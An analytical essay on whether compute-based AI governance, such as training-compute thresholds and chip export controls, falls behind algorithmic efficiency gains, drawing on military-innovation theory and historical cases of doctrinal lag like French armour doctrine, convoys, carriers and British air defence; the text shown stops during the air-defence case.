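# Is compute-centred AI strategy vulnerable to doctrinal lag after efficiency shocks?

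## Compute, algorithmic efficiency and military doctrine: the basic terms

Compute-centred AI strategy is government policy that treats access to computing power as the main source of advantage in artificial intelligence, or as the main point at which to control it. Some governments restrict the export of advanced chips. Others are building data centres, or have passed laws that impose duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computation to train a model. The reasoning is that training with more computation has generally produced more capable models, and that large amounts of computation need hardware, which officials can count.

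But how much computation a capability requires depends on the methods available. Suppose a legislature orders safety tests for every model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, because a worrying capability takes roughly that much when the law is drafted. Two years later, a company uses better methods to reach the same capability with a ninth of the computation, so the law doesn't cover its model. A government that had kept a rival from buying enough chips for a 10^26 run would have a similar problem, because the rival would now need fewer chips. Such a fall in the computation required is an efficiency shock if it is large or sudden enough to upset existing policy. Scholars of war have long studied how well armed forces cope when technology changes after they have settled on a way of fighting. Their work offers one way to judge whether governments are adjusting in time.

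### Training compute, FLOP and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts the parameters by exposing the model to data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

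A FLOP count is a total number of operations. It is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the measure of speed that chip makers use to rate their products. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP/s would be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 such chips a year. In practice it would take more chips or more time, because real training runs do not keep chips at full speed.

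Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers track its progress by pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The later stages are called post-training. They include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as solving maths problems or writing code, and the training process rewards successful attempts.

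Whether to count post-training as part of training compute used to be a minor question. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out, partly because fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Post-training methods could nonetheless improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much compute this takes. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, developers publish too little about post-training compute to allow a reliable estimate of its growth rate.

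Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates training compute, which creates models, from inference compute, which runs them. Answering one request takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model answers so many that inference can use far more compute than training over the model's lifetime. Extra inference compute also makes models more capable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that many post-training methods work by teaching a model to make better use of it. A law that counts only training FLOP misses that part of the gain.

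### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields per unit of compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) count one method as twice as efficient as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. The improvement can come from a new model design, a better training procedure or cleaner data. Epoch AI suspects that much of it comes from data, which would make the term "algorithmic" somewhat misleading.

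Cheaper hardware and better algorithms both lower the price of training a model, but they affect a legal compute threshold differently. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop that Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute to better chips and better algorithms together. If chips get cheaper, 10^26 FLOP still trains an equally capable model, but more companies can afford that much compute and so cross the threshold. If algorithms improve, the same 10^26 FLOP trains a more capable model, so the threshold corresponds to a different level of capability than it did when it was set.

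Effective compute combines the quantity of computation with the quality of the method:

E = C × A

C is training compute in FLOP. A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, in which A = 1. E is the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with base-year methods.

If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP in the base year and efficiency triples each year, A is 3 after one year and 9 after two. The capability still requires E = 10^26, so after two years it needs C = E ÷ A = 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That takes roughly 1,100 chips running for a year instead of 10,000. A developer who keeps all 10,000 can train a model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP with base-year methods.

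The tripling is an assumption. It is close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023, but *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The two-year result depends heavily on the rate chosen. At tenfold a year, the same capability would need only 10^24 FLOP.

In an early use of the formula, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

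The formula simplifies by using the same A for everybody. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces A with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with C ÷ f(C) operations matches the old method with C. If f(C) rises with C, the improvement is a scale-dependent innovation. It might halve a university laboratory's compute needs and cut a leading company's by nine-tenths. A also depends on how performance is measured, and a method that greatly lowers pretraining loss may do less for, say, writing software. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using effective compute in rules for reasons like these. There is no agreed measure of performance, and outsiders often lack the access needed to take measurements.

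### Three policies that use compute for different ends

An efficiency gain lets more people afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets anyone with a fixed budget achieve better performance, which they call the performance effect. If everyone shares in the gain, a developer with a hundred times the compute of its competitors still has a hundred times as much. It reaches new capabilities first, and others reach them later and more cheaply. Which effect matters more depends on what a government wants to use compute for.

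Export controls on chips are meant to deny compute to a rival. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a possible success for the United States, in which strong controls and tight security around finished models preserve its lead and Washington can govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a time, without an agreement with other countries. For a rival with a fixed stock of chips, a ninefold gain in efficiency has the same effect as a ninefold increase in chips. That defeats a policy meant to keep the rival below some fixed capability. A policy meant only to keep the rival behind may still work, because the leader has had the same ninefold gain.

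In a national build-up, a country invests in compute to gain an advantage. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. An efficiency shock can make such an investment more valuable. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that better hardware helps only those who buy the new chips, while better software raises the output of every chip already installed. The country with the most chips therefore gains the most from a new algorithm, provided it can obtain the algorithm.

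The leader's extra compute adds almost nothing on tasks where performance is near a ceiling, so smaller competitors catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little to gain since. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) makes the point more broadly by comparing a developer on a constant budget of $1,000 with one whose budget grows exponentially. The bigger spender's advantage in training loss widens at first, then begins to shrink as returns diminish and both developers benefit from better algorithms and hardware. A small gap in loss could still mean a large gap in what the models can do, so this result does not settle whether the build-up is worthwhile.

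A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, such as notifying a regulator or testing for dangerous capabilities. Heim and Koessler defend it as an initial filter for finding models that need oversight. Training compute is only a rough proxy for risk, but a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it. Most alternatives have neither advantage. Of the three policies, this one is the most directly exposed to efficiency gains, because the threshold is a fixed number. *The Closing Window* warns that as efficiency rises, regulators must lower the threshold to keep catching the same capability, and that dangerous training eventually becomes possible on small clusters of chips that nobody monitors. Even an outdated threshold is still somewhat useful, because the largest developers exceed it and are likely to develop new dangerous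 capabilities first, but it misses later models that match those capabilities with less compute.

The same efficiency shock can make a threshold out of date, weaken an export control or leave it intact, and make a national data centre programme more valuable. When the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months and with less training compute, it did not affect all these policies in the same way.

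Capability can also spread without any new efficiency at the leading edge. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and needed about 3% of the compute. Only the follower saves compute, since someone first has to train the stronger model. Users of an open-weight model don't have to train one at all, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Distillation and open-weight models weaken export controls more than the case for building data centres, which are needed to run models as well as to train them.

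### Doctrine, doctrinal lag and premature change

Doctrine is an organisation's settled beliefs about how to use its means to reach its ends. The Strategy Bridge's *The Nature of Military Doctrine* (2017) defines military doctrine as "a tangible representation of a military's institutional belief system", covering how a force understands, prepares for and conducts its activities. Armies publish their doctrine in manuals, but governments have no manual for compute, so analysts have to infer their beliefs about it from statutes, export rules and officials' reasons for budgets.

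Doctrinal lag occurs when a doctrine persists after the conditions that justified it have changed. NATO's guide to writing doctrine, *AAP-47* (2019), requires doctrine to adapt as capabilities change, but revising the text may not be enough. *What we disagree about when we disagree about doctrine* (2024) reports that scholars think deep beliefs about war can survive such a revision. A regulator could likewise cut a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP and still believe that training compute is the right measure, even as capability comes increasingly from inference.

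Premature change is the opposite of doctrinal lag: it means dropping a working doctrine for an unproven one. *On Optimism about New Military Technologies* finds that American military planners are prone to the optimism behind this error, overestimating what a new technology will do in the short term and underestimating its effects in the long term. The equivalent in AI policy would be to abolish chip controls because of one cheap model.

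Telling these errors apart in AI policy requires evidence of how long a government takes to notice a change, how long it then takes to revise the rule, and whether the revision fits the change. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and the government takes T years to notice the change and revise the rule, a threshold that was right at the start will be too high by a factor of g^T. With g = 3, a delay of two months makes it 20% too high, and a delay of two years makes it too high by a factor of nine. Heim and Koessler thought officials should check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating. The starting date of the first delay is often disputable because, as Tadepalli notes, estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. Officials can fairly be blamed only for delay after credible evidence was public.

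Fit is harder to judge because the right response to an efficiency gain is not always obvious. Lowering a threshold keeps it tied to the same capability, but it also brings in start-ups and universities that can now train such models, and Heim and Koessler treat the burden on them as a reason to raise the threshold. A government that reviews its threshold, weighs these effects and leaves the figure unchanged has not fallen behind. The signs of lag are a missing review, or a defence of the rule that repeats the original reasons after the facts behind them have changed. The signs of premature change would be a fast decision based on a single result, the loss of a tool that still worked, and perhaps a later attempt to bring it back.

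## Theories of why armed forces misjudge new technologies

Most researchers who study military innovation have tried to explain doctrinal lag, in which an army has a new technology, and often officers who understand it, but goes to war with a doctrine that makes poor use of it. Fewer have studied why armies sometimes change too much. The main theories differ on whether the push for change comes from outside the organisation or from within it, and therefore on where an observer should look for signs of trouble.

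### Posen: change under outside pressure

The usual starting point is Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. Posen treats an army as a large bureaucracy, which gets reliable results from thousands of people by giving them standard procedures. A new doctrine makes many of those procedures useless for a time. This is dangerous for an army because war may break out after the troops have dropped the old method but before they have learned the new one.

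Armies also face more uncertainty than other public bodies. In a summary of Posen's later work, the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, lists several sources of this uncertainty, including civilian officials who may intervene, members with differing motives and a shortage of realistic practice. An army may wait twenty years for a war against a comparable enemy, while a fire brigade fights fires every week. Officers are reluctant to give up their doctrine because it makes the uncertainty easier to live with.

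A service left to itself tends to stagnate. Posen explains how it changes with balance of power theory, which holds that states respond to the strength of their rivals. As a threat grows, political leaders start to take an interest in military plans and can force a service to revise them. They usually lack the technical knowledge to do this alone, so they rely on unorthodox officers, whom Posen calls mavericks. Defeat can also force a service to change, because it discredits the old doctrine and its defenders.

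If Posen is right, doctrinal change should cluster after defeats and before expected wars, and doctrine should lag most during a long, quiet peace. His best supporting case is Britain's air defence before 1940, which ministers promoted although the Royal Air Force preferred to invest in bombers. But Posen did not think a doctrine was bad just because it was old. Tuck (2023), a strategic studies scholar at King's College London, notes that Posen suggested "stability" as a less loaded word than "stagnation", because innovation can disrupt an organisation that was working well.

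### Rosen: change from within the service

The political scientist Stephen Rosen agreed that armies resist change, remarking that "they are designed not to change" (quoted in Mitchell, *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation*). But in *Winning the Next War* (1991), he argued that military services can respond to a shift in the international situation on their own, and rejected the idea that they are doomed to fight the last war until somebody intervenes.

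In peacetime, by Rosen's account, the process begins with senior officers who have succeeded by the service's existing standards. They form a new "theory of victory", an explanation of what the next war will be like and how to win it. They then turn the theory into everyday tasks that officers must perform well, and they open a route to promotion for those who specialise in them. The promotion route matters because ambitious young officers avoid a speciality whose members never become generals or admirals. A junior enthusiast can write articles about a new weapon but cannot promote the people who would use it. The process is slow because it can take a generation for officers trained in the new method to reach the top.

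In a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, Sloan (1994) reviewed these theories for lessons the navy could use. He concluded that people naturally resist change unless it looks like a better way of doing what they already do. That helps explain why a reformer with conventional credentials might succeed where an outsider fails.

Rosen and Posen disagree even about Britain's air defences, which Rosen traces to work that air force officers had been doing for years before ministers stepped in. Dates can help test the two theories. If Posen is right, there should be little serious work before the outside push, whereas Rosen's theory implies that experiments, trained units and a group of rising officers should already exist by then. The evidence may partly support both theories, since ministers can speed up a programme that officers began but can't choose an option that nobody has developed.

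The theories also lead to different advice. Posen's implies that a government facing a stagnant service should find a maverick and back him. Rosen thought this could backfire, because a service distrusts officers who go over its head. Charles de Gaulle's standing in the French army fell in the 1930s after he asked a politician to support his plan for armoured forces, which fits Rosen's view.

### Wrong measures of effectiveness

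Rosen argued that evidence from battle helps an army correct its mistakes only if the army is measuring the right thing. A measure of effectiveness is the indicator an organisation uses to judge whether its operations are bringing it closer to its goal. If the indicator does not track progress towards the goal, the organisation can improve by its own measure for years while losing the war.

Suppose a navy has to protect merchant ships from submarines. In the first month, its escorts hunt the submarines and sink six, while the merchant fleet loses sixty ships. In the second month, the escorts stay beside the merchant ships and sink only two submarines, but the fleet loses twenty ships. If the navy measures its performance by submarines sunk, it will conclude that its performance fell by two-thirds and go back to hunting, whereas counting merchant ships lost would lead it to keep the escorts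 where they are.

More data of the same kind would not correct the first navy's mistake. Its staff could improve their search patterns and report a better total each month. Somebody has to question what the total is for to notice the problem, and then collect figures the navy has not been collecting. Rosen thought this made wartime innovation difficult, because it takes time and the war may end first.

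In peacetime there may be no results to measure, and results from a different kind of war are an imperfect substitute. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* notes that American forces had used recent innovations with great success, but not in the kind of combat planners ultimately intended them for. Such success could make a force more confident in a measure that will later fail it.

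### Kier: organisational culture and domestic politics

Posen and Rosen both assume that somebody, whether a minister or an admiral, eventually reads the strategic situation correctly. Elizabeth Kier doubted that it has one correct reading. Her book *Imagining War* (1997) studies the French and British forces between the world wars, and Kier (1996), in *The Culture of National Security*, summarizes her main argument.

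Her explanation has two steps. First, politicians consider who will control military power at home when they make decisions about the armed forces, such as how long conscripts must serve. Second, officers design a doctrine within those limits, and their organisation's culture affects which options they can imagine. By culture she means the assumptions, values and knowledge that members of a particular service share. Neither a national character nor a universal "military mind" would explain why services differ.

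In France, the left feared that a long-serving professional army might turn against the republic, and parliament cut conscription to one year in 1928. French officers believed that soldiers with so little training could only defend, so they adopted a defensive doctrine. Kier argues that the shorter term did not require a defensive doctrine. The German army, for example, had used reservists in attacks in 1914.

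Kier argues that officers sincerely believed this and weren't merely saying it to protect their own interests, because the belief sometimes led them into mistakes that could not benefit an army. Before the First World War, French commanders dismissed intelligence that Germany would put its reservists in the front line, and so underestimated the attacking force by at least 680,000 men. She also looks for cases in which people in the same position reach opposite conclusions. After the war, France and Britain both wanted a weak Germany, but France proposed to allow it only conscripts, while Britain proposed only professionals.

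Kier uses the French case against Posen. France's doctrine turned defensive by 1929, before Hitler took power or Germany began to rearm, so the growth of German power can't have caused the change. France's weakness doesn't explain it either, because French planners argued in the 1920s that a weaker country must attack and win quickly, and in the 1930s that it must defend and wait for allies. In 1936 the government added five billion francs to the nine billion the French army had asked for, whereas Posen's view of bureaucracies would suggest that the services always seek more money.

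Posen argues that France chose a defensive doctrine because it needed British help and didn't want to look aggressive. Kier found no evidence that this concerned either government, and she notes that France was willing to annoy Britain on many other matters. Her argument about timing is stronger because it doesn't depend on guessing at motives. She allows for Posen's view in some cases, since she expects politicians' decisions to follow outside threats more closely where they agree about the army's place in society, as they did in Britain.

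In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* (2000), a review of Kier's book, the historian Douglas Porch argued that the British and French doctrines did not cause the defeat, and that the two armies had failed to carry them out effectively. If he is right, Kier was wrong about the doctrine's effect in 1940 but could still be right about its origins. His criticism also means that a lost battle is weak evidence of doctrinal lag, because an army can lose with a sound doctrine.

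A cultural explanation is circular if the only evidence of officers' culture is the doctrine it is meant to explain. Kier addresses this by studying training manuals, academy courses, professional journals and internal correspondence, and by finding out which ideas members treated as deviant. The theory can then be tested, because it predicts that two services with the same technology and a similar threat will choose differently if their cultures differ.

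### Horowitz: the cost of adopting an innovation

Even a service that wants to change may be unable to. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, developed a theory of this problem in a dissertation and then in a book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which argues that the money and organisational change an innovation requires determine how it spreads. A state that cannot meet these requirements can try to counter the innovation, find an ally that has it or move towards neutrality.

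Financial intensity is the money needed to adopt an innovation. It depends heavily on the price of each unit of equipment, and it tends to be lower if civilian buyers also want the technology, because companies then pay for much of its development. Organisational capital is an armed force's capacity to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Horowitz judges it by how much a force spends on experiments, how old the organisation is and how broadly it defines its main task. An old service with one narrow task will find it hardest to change.

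If the price of an innovation falls, more states can afford it, but they must still be able to reorganise their forces to use it. Suppose that ten of fifty states can afford a new weapon and twenty could reorganise to use it, but only four can do both and adopt it. If the price then falls until all fifty can pay, the number of adopters can rise to twenty. The sixteen newcomers are all states that couldn't afford the weapon before, and six of the ten that always could still can't use it. A fall in cost can therefore upset the balance of power more when the organisational requirement is high, because old and wealthy forces may be among those left behind. When the financial and organisational requirements are both low, almost every state adopts the innovation and none keeps an advantage for long.

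Aircraft carriers were expensive and required a lot of organizational change, and very few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs little, but some long-established militant groups were slow to adopt it because it did not fit the way they already worked.

The pace of adoption can also mislead observers. Innovations often spread along an S-shaped curve, as a review of Horowitz's book notes, with few adopters at first and then many in a short time. An organisation that sees few early adopters may conclude that it has plenty of time. According to The Signal (2025), Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues in a book that armed forces copy and counter new technology so quickly in war that the benefit of having it first soon disappears. Horowitz would expect this for innovations that are cheap and easy to absorb, such as small drones, but much less for aircraft carriers.

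The theory's weak point is organisational capital, because a force's ability to reorganise is hard to measure until it tries, whereas the price of a weapon is easy to look up. Horowitz's rough indicators reduce the risk of inferring this ability from whether the force succeeded. His definition of an innovation also deliberately leaves out whether the innovation makes a force more effective, so the theory can show who will adopt a new method but not whether they should adopt it.

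### Kuo: innovation that does harm

Kendrick Kuo, also of the US Naval War College, thinks the field neglected that last question. In *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021), an early version of his article "Dangerous Changes" (2022), he argues that innovation can weaken an armed force. He cites an influential survey by Adam Grissom, which found that scholars tended to count a change as an innovation only if it had improved performance. Rosen, for instance, wrote that an extensive search had found no clear case of bad innovation in the American military, whose mistakes all seemed to be failures to innovate. Researchers who study mostly successes will find that innovation helps.

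Kuo's theory starts from the gap between what a government asks a military service to do and the resources it provides. If only commitments grow or only resources shrink, the service is under pressure but can still experiment patiently and keep most of its existing methods. If both happen at once, which Kuo calls a "wicked mismatch", officers begin to doubt that the service can do its job or even justify its existence. Innovation then becomes attractive because it promises more results for less money and lets politicians avoid raising the budget or giving up a commitment.

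This sense of crisis damages how the service makes decisions. Officers become receptive to radical proposals to replace old capabilities with the new one. They read limited trial results generously and may assume that a method suited to one kind of war will suit all of them. They also hurry, which leaves sceptics less time to find faults. When war comes, the new capability does not work as promised, and the troops have lost the skills that would have made up for it.

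His main case is the British army, which built tank-heavy armoured divisions between the wars and did badly with them in North Africa in 1941 and 1942. It improved after its commanders brought back older methods of combining infantry and artillery. Germany, under less severe pressure, fitted tanks into methods it already had.

Kuo argues that lack of money alone does not explain the British failure, because the German army, which the Treaty of Versailles had restricted, had even less experience with tanks, and Britain was building more tanks a month than Germany by August 1939. The mistake was also foreseeable, since critics had warned before the war that tanks would break down and that anti-tank guns would stop them. A more serious limitation is that Kuo treats Britain as the paper's only direct test. Kuo also says that the theory does not predict whether innovation under milder pressure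 will succeed.

Kuo and Kier disagree sharply about the British army. Kier writes that it adopted a defensive doctrine and pushed aside officers who wanted to use tanks in mass attacks. Kuo writes that nearly all its senior officers accepted mechanisation and argued mainly about the pace, and that the army ended up relying on tanks too much. Some historians support his account, having questioned the older story of conservative generals blocking reform since the 1980s. Because experts disagree about whether the army changed too slowly or too soon, knowing that its doctrine failed is not enough to tell which happened.

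Posen and Kuo also disagree about outside pressure, which Posen sees as the cure for stagnation and Kuo as a possible cause of reckless gambles. Both can be right if the effect depends on how much pressure a service faces and whether it has the means to respond. In his dissertation, Kuo (2022) argues that civilian and military leaders both shape innovation, which doesn't fit theories that place the source of change wholly outside or wholly inside the service.

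Rosen's *Winning the Next War* offers a partial answer to the risk of choosing the wrong technology. A service can hedge by developing several options as far as prototypes and delaying large purchases of any of them until it knows more. This takes time and some money, but it keeps the old capability in place while the new one is tested.

### Observable signs of lag and premature change

An ignored warning does little by itself to show which error was made, because defenders of an old doctrine and champions of a new one both overrule their critics. The amount of change is not much help either. Tuck cites the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who found that people who made fewer changes tended to get better results, partly because they tested their ideas more carefully. The useful evidence is what decision-makers knew, when they knew it and what they did to check.

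Signs of doctrinal lag:

- Leaders review the doctrine only after a failure or an order from outside, although good evidence against it was available earlier. This follows from Posen's theory.
- People who master the new methods do not get promoted. Rosen would look here first, because official speeches can welcome a technology long before careers depend on it.
- The organisation reports steady progress by its usual measure while its actual goal gets no closer, and nobody has authority to change the measure.
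- Staff reject information because it conflicts with a shared assumption, or never discuss an option that a similar organisation has already adopted. Kier's method of looking for taboo ideas helps to find these gaps.
- Plans treat a capability as too expensive for others after its price has fallen. On Horowitz's theory, planners should then be asking which organisations are able to absorb it.

Signs of premature change:

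- Leaders take on more commitments with fewer resources, and present the new method as a way to avoid choosing between them.
- They cut the old capability before the new one has passed realistic trials, or shorten the trials to meet a deadline.
- They generalise from a narrow success, and answer specific objections by assuming that somebody will solve the problem later.
- They buy the equipment without changing training, careers or organisation. Horowitz's theory implies that they will then have paid for a capability they cannot use.
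- They later bring back what they abandoned. Kuo treats this as a final indicator of harmful innovation, but it appears only after the damage, and a service may also restore an old method because its enemy or its task has changed.

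## Historical cases: doctrine that lagged, adapted or changed too soon

### The French army and methodical battle

After the First World War, the French army believed that firepower won battles and that senior commanders had to direct it closely. In *Au Contact*, Passmore (2025) explains how this "methodical" doctrine worked under the army's 1921 manual. In an attack, artillery took the ground, and infantry supported by tanks moved up in short bounds to occupy it. In defence, the army held a continuous front and sealed off any breach before counterattacking. The method suited conscripts with little training, and officers associated it with the victory of 1918.

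In the 1930s tanks became faster, and radios allowed commanders to direct them on the move. Germany began to rearm openly in March 1935. Some French officers had already called for large armoured units. Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, cites General Estienne, the founder of the French tank force, who proposed an early form of armoured division in 1922, and General Doumenc, who wanted large armoured units in 1927. Charles de Gaulle proposed six largely armoured divisions in 1934. The best evidence for such units came in September 1939, when German armour helped to defeat Poland in about five weeks. Even then, the French army's operations bureau concluded that the army's tactics needed no change.

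The army had put its tanks under infantry control in the 1920s. In 1935 the high command declared that only it could define doctrine, and the revised manual that followed kept to the principles of 1918. According to the manual, anti-tank guns would now stop tanks as machine guns had once stopped infantry. By Doughty's account, the army formed its first armoured division in October 1939, seventeen years after Estienne's proposal and seven months before the German attack.

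Doughty thinks de Gaulle made the delay worse. De Gaulle wanted 100,000 professional soldiers to man the new divisions, which revived the left's fear of a professional army. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, later said the idea of large armoured units had tempted him but he firmly opposed a professional army. Every war minister from 1932 to 1940 rejected the plan. Most of the public argument was about who would serve in the tanks, and much less was about the merits of massing them.

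Germany attacked France on 10 May 1940 and defeated it in six weeks. Doughty counts 2,431 French tanks and 2,439 German ones on the western front. The Germans concentrated theirs in ten armoured divisions, while the French had three armoured and three mechanised divisions and spread another 27 tank battalions among their armies. According to Small Wars Journal, the French army also spent only 0.15% of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939, because field telephones and couriers were fast enough for a slow, planned battle.

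Other historians besides Porch also doubt that doctrine decided the campaign. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, blames the Allied plan. General Gamelin, the Allied commander, sent his best mobile troops into Belgium and the Netherlands, including an army he had once held in reserve. The main German force then broke through farther south, near Sedan. Passmore adds that the fighting at Sedan set elite German units against poor French ones, so it is a bad basis for judging French tactics in general. The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?* points to Gembloux, in Belgium, where French troops fought as their doctrine intended and beat German armour. The French army was slow to organise its tanks, but historians disagree about how much that contributed to the defeat.

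### The Admiralty and the convoy

Early in 1917 the British Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, believed that warships protected trade best by patrolling the shipping routes and hunting submarines. It thought that convoys, groups of merchant ships sailing together under escort, would give submarines a larger target and that merchant captains could not keep formation. On 1 February Germany began to sink merchant ships without restriction, and in April the Allies lost 226 ships of more than 500 tons to the campaign.

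The Admiralty also thought it had far too few escorts, and its statistics seemed to prove it. Grey River Argus' *The Submarines* (1917), a New Zealand newspaper report dated 18 April, gives the official figures for one week as 2,379 arrivals at British ports and 2,331 sailings. Submarines sank 28 merchant ships that week, 19 of them over 1,600 tons. The Spectator (1917) called the week's losses "a little worse than last week, but not specially bad".

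But the totals included small coastal and cross-Channel vessels, some of which entered and left port several times a week. Also on 18 April, a member of parliament asked what proportion of the voyages were transatlantic. The Admiralty replied that dividing up the return would serve "no useful purpose, so far as can be seen" (Hansard, 1917). It had a motive for publishing a large total, which made the losses look small to neutral shipowners and to Germany. Historians have usually held that the figure also misled the Admiralty's own staff.

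Commander Reginald Henderson, who organised escorts for ships carrying coal to France, got better figures from the Ministry of Shipping. The usual estimate is that only 120 to 140 ocean-going ships arrived each week, with a similar number leaving. If a convoy of twenty ships needed eight destroyers, which is close to what the navy used that summer, escorting all 2,379 arrivals would take about 119 convoys and 950 destroyer escorts a week, when the navy had 279 destroyers in home waters. Escorting 140 ocean-going ships would take seven convoys and 56 destroyers. Counting only ocean voyages also raises the loss rate from 0.6% (28 losses in 4,710 voyages) to roughly 7% (19 large ships lost in about 260 voyages).

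The coal ships had sailed in escorted groups since February and lost very few vessels, so evidence for convoys was available within weeks of the new German campaign. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, Henderson and other officers risked their careers by taking their case to the War Cabinet without their superiors' knowledge. The Admiralty approved a trial on 27 April. Lloyd George, the prime minister, later took credit for the decision, but he did not visit the Admiralty to press the matter until 30 April, and historians still disagree about how much his pressure mattered.

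The first convoy from the United States left on 24 May with twelve ships, and eight destroyers met it on the British side. *Appendix A Convoy System*, from the official naval history, lists 15 Atlantic convoys in July and 70 in September. Sims (1917), the American naval commander in Europe, reported to Washington in *Progress with Convoys* that nine regular convoys were reaching Britain every eight days by 11 September. The Admiralty took three months from February to change its mind and about four more to build the system. The delay was more than two years if counted from Germany's first submarine campaign against merchant shipping in 1915.

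According to the monthly totals in the naval history, about 5,090 ships sailed in Atlantic convoys between May and December, and 63 ships (1.2%) were lost, including stragglers and a few escorts. *British Shipping Records*, a newspaper summary of the War Cabinet's report on 1917, gives a loss rate of 0.58% for convoyed ships, perhaps because the report covered other routes. By either figure, convoys were much safer than independent sailing had been in April.

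The shortage of escorts was partly real. The United States entered the war in April, and by June it had 28 destroyers at Queenstown in Ireland. But on an average day in April, 50 of the 99 destroyers attached to Britain's main battle fleet were in harbour. The British navy was keeping them ready in case the German fleet came out, but it could have used some as escorts if it had been willing to accept more risk from the German fleet.

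### American aircraft carriers

Between the wars, most American admirals expected a line of battleships to decide a war at sea, while aircraft scouted for it and reported where its shells fell. Then aircraft became able to carry heavier bombs farther. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also limited battleships but allowed the navy to turn two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, which entered service in 1927.

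No navy had yet fought a carrier battle, so the Americans had to produce their own evidence. At the Naval War College, which Sims ran after returning from the war in Europe, officers fought imaginary battles with model ships and detailed rules for damage. The games suggested that a carrier's strength depended on how many aircraft it could launch together. Captain Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the college, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925 and tested this on the *Langley*, a small experimental carrier. His crews learned to move aircraft around the deck faster, and the ship went from operating about a dozen aircraft to about forty.

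In January 1929, during a fleet exercise, the *Saratoga* left the battleships and launched some 70 aircraft at the Panama Canal before dawn. The umpires ruled that the attack had succeeded and that the defenders had sunk the carrier. The navy learned from these rulings that carriers could strike on their own but were easy to lose.

The navy had set up a Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, and a 1926 law reserved command of carriers for officers qualified in aviation. This gave ambitious officers a reason to learn to fly. Ernest King, who led the navy in the Second World War, became a pilot at 48. *Winning the Next War* counts carrier aviation among the innovations that needed simulation and internal politics before they became effective in combat.

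The *Langley* had entered service in 1922, so the US Navy had almost twenty years to prepare before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. By then the navy had seven fleet carriers and was still building battleships. The attack hastened the change of doctrine because it disabled much of the American battle line and left the carriers as the main striking force. At Midway in June 1942, American carrier aircraft sank four Japanese carriers, and the navy lost one of its own. It is hard to know how boldly the admirals would have used their carriers if the battle line had remained intact.

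### British air defence

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, warned parliament that "the bomber will always get through". Many Royal Air Force officers agreed. By the time fighters had taken off and climbed, the bombers might already be over London, and keeping enough fighters in the air all day would have taken far more aircraft than Britain had. The air force's main plan was to bomb the enemy's cities in return.

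On 26 February 1935, near Daventry in central England, the radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt and his assistant picked up radio waves reflected from a bomber about eight miles away. This was the first British demonstration of what became radar. A longer-range version would give fighters time to climb, but it was not yet clear how controllers could turn a bomber's position over the sea into an order a pilot could use.

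The air force worked on that problem before its radar was finished. In 1936, at Biggin Hill airfield, controllers practised guiding fighters to bombers using the kind of information they expected radar to supply. In the resulting system, staff at coastal stations telephoned their sightings to a central room, where others compared them and removed duplicates, and controllers passed the results to fighter squadrons by radio. Volunteer observers tracked aircraft once they had crossed the coast, because the radar looked out to sea. Much of this network of observers, telephones and plotting tables came from the defence of London in 1917 and 1918.

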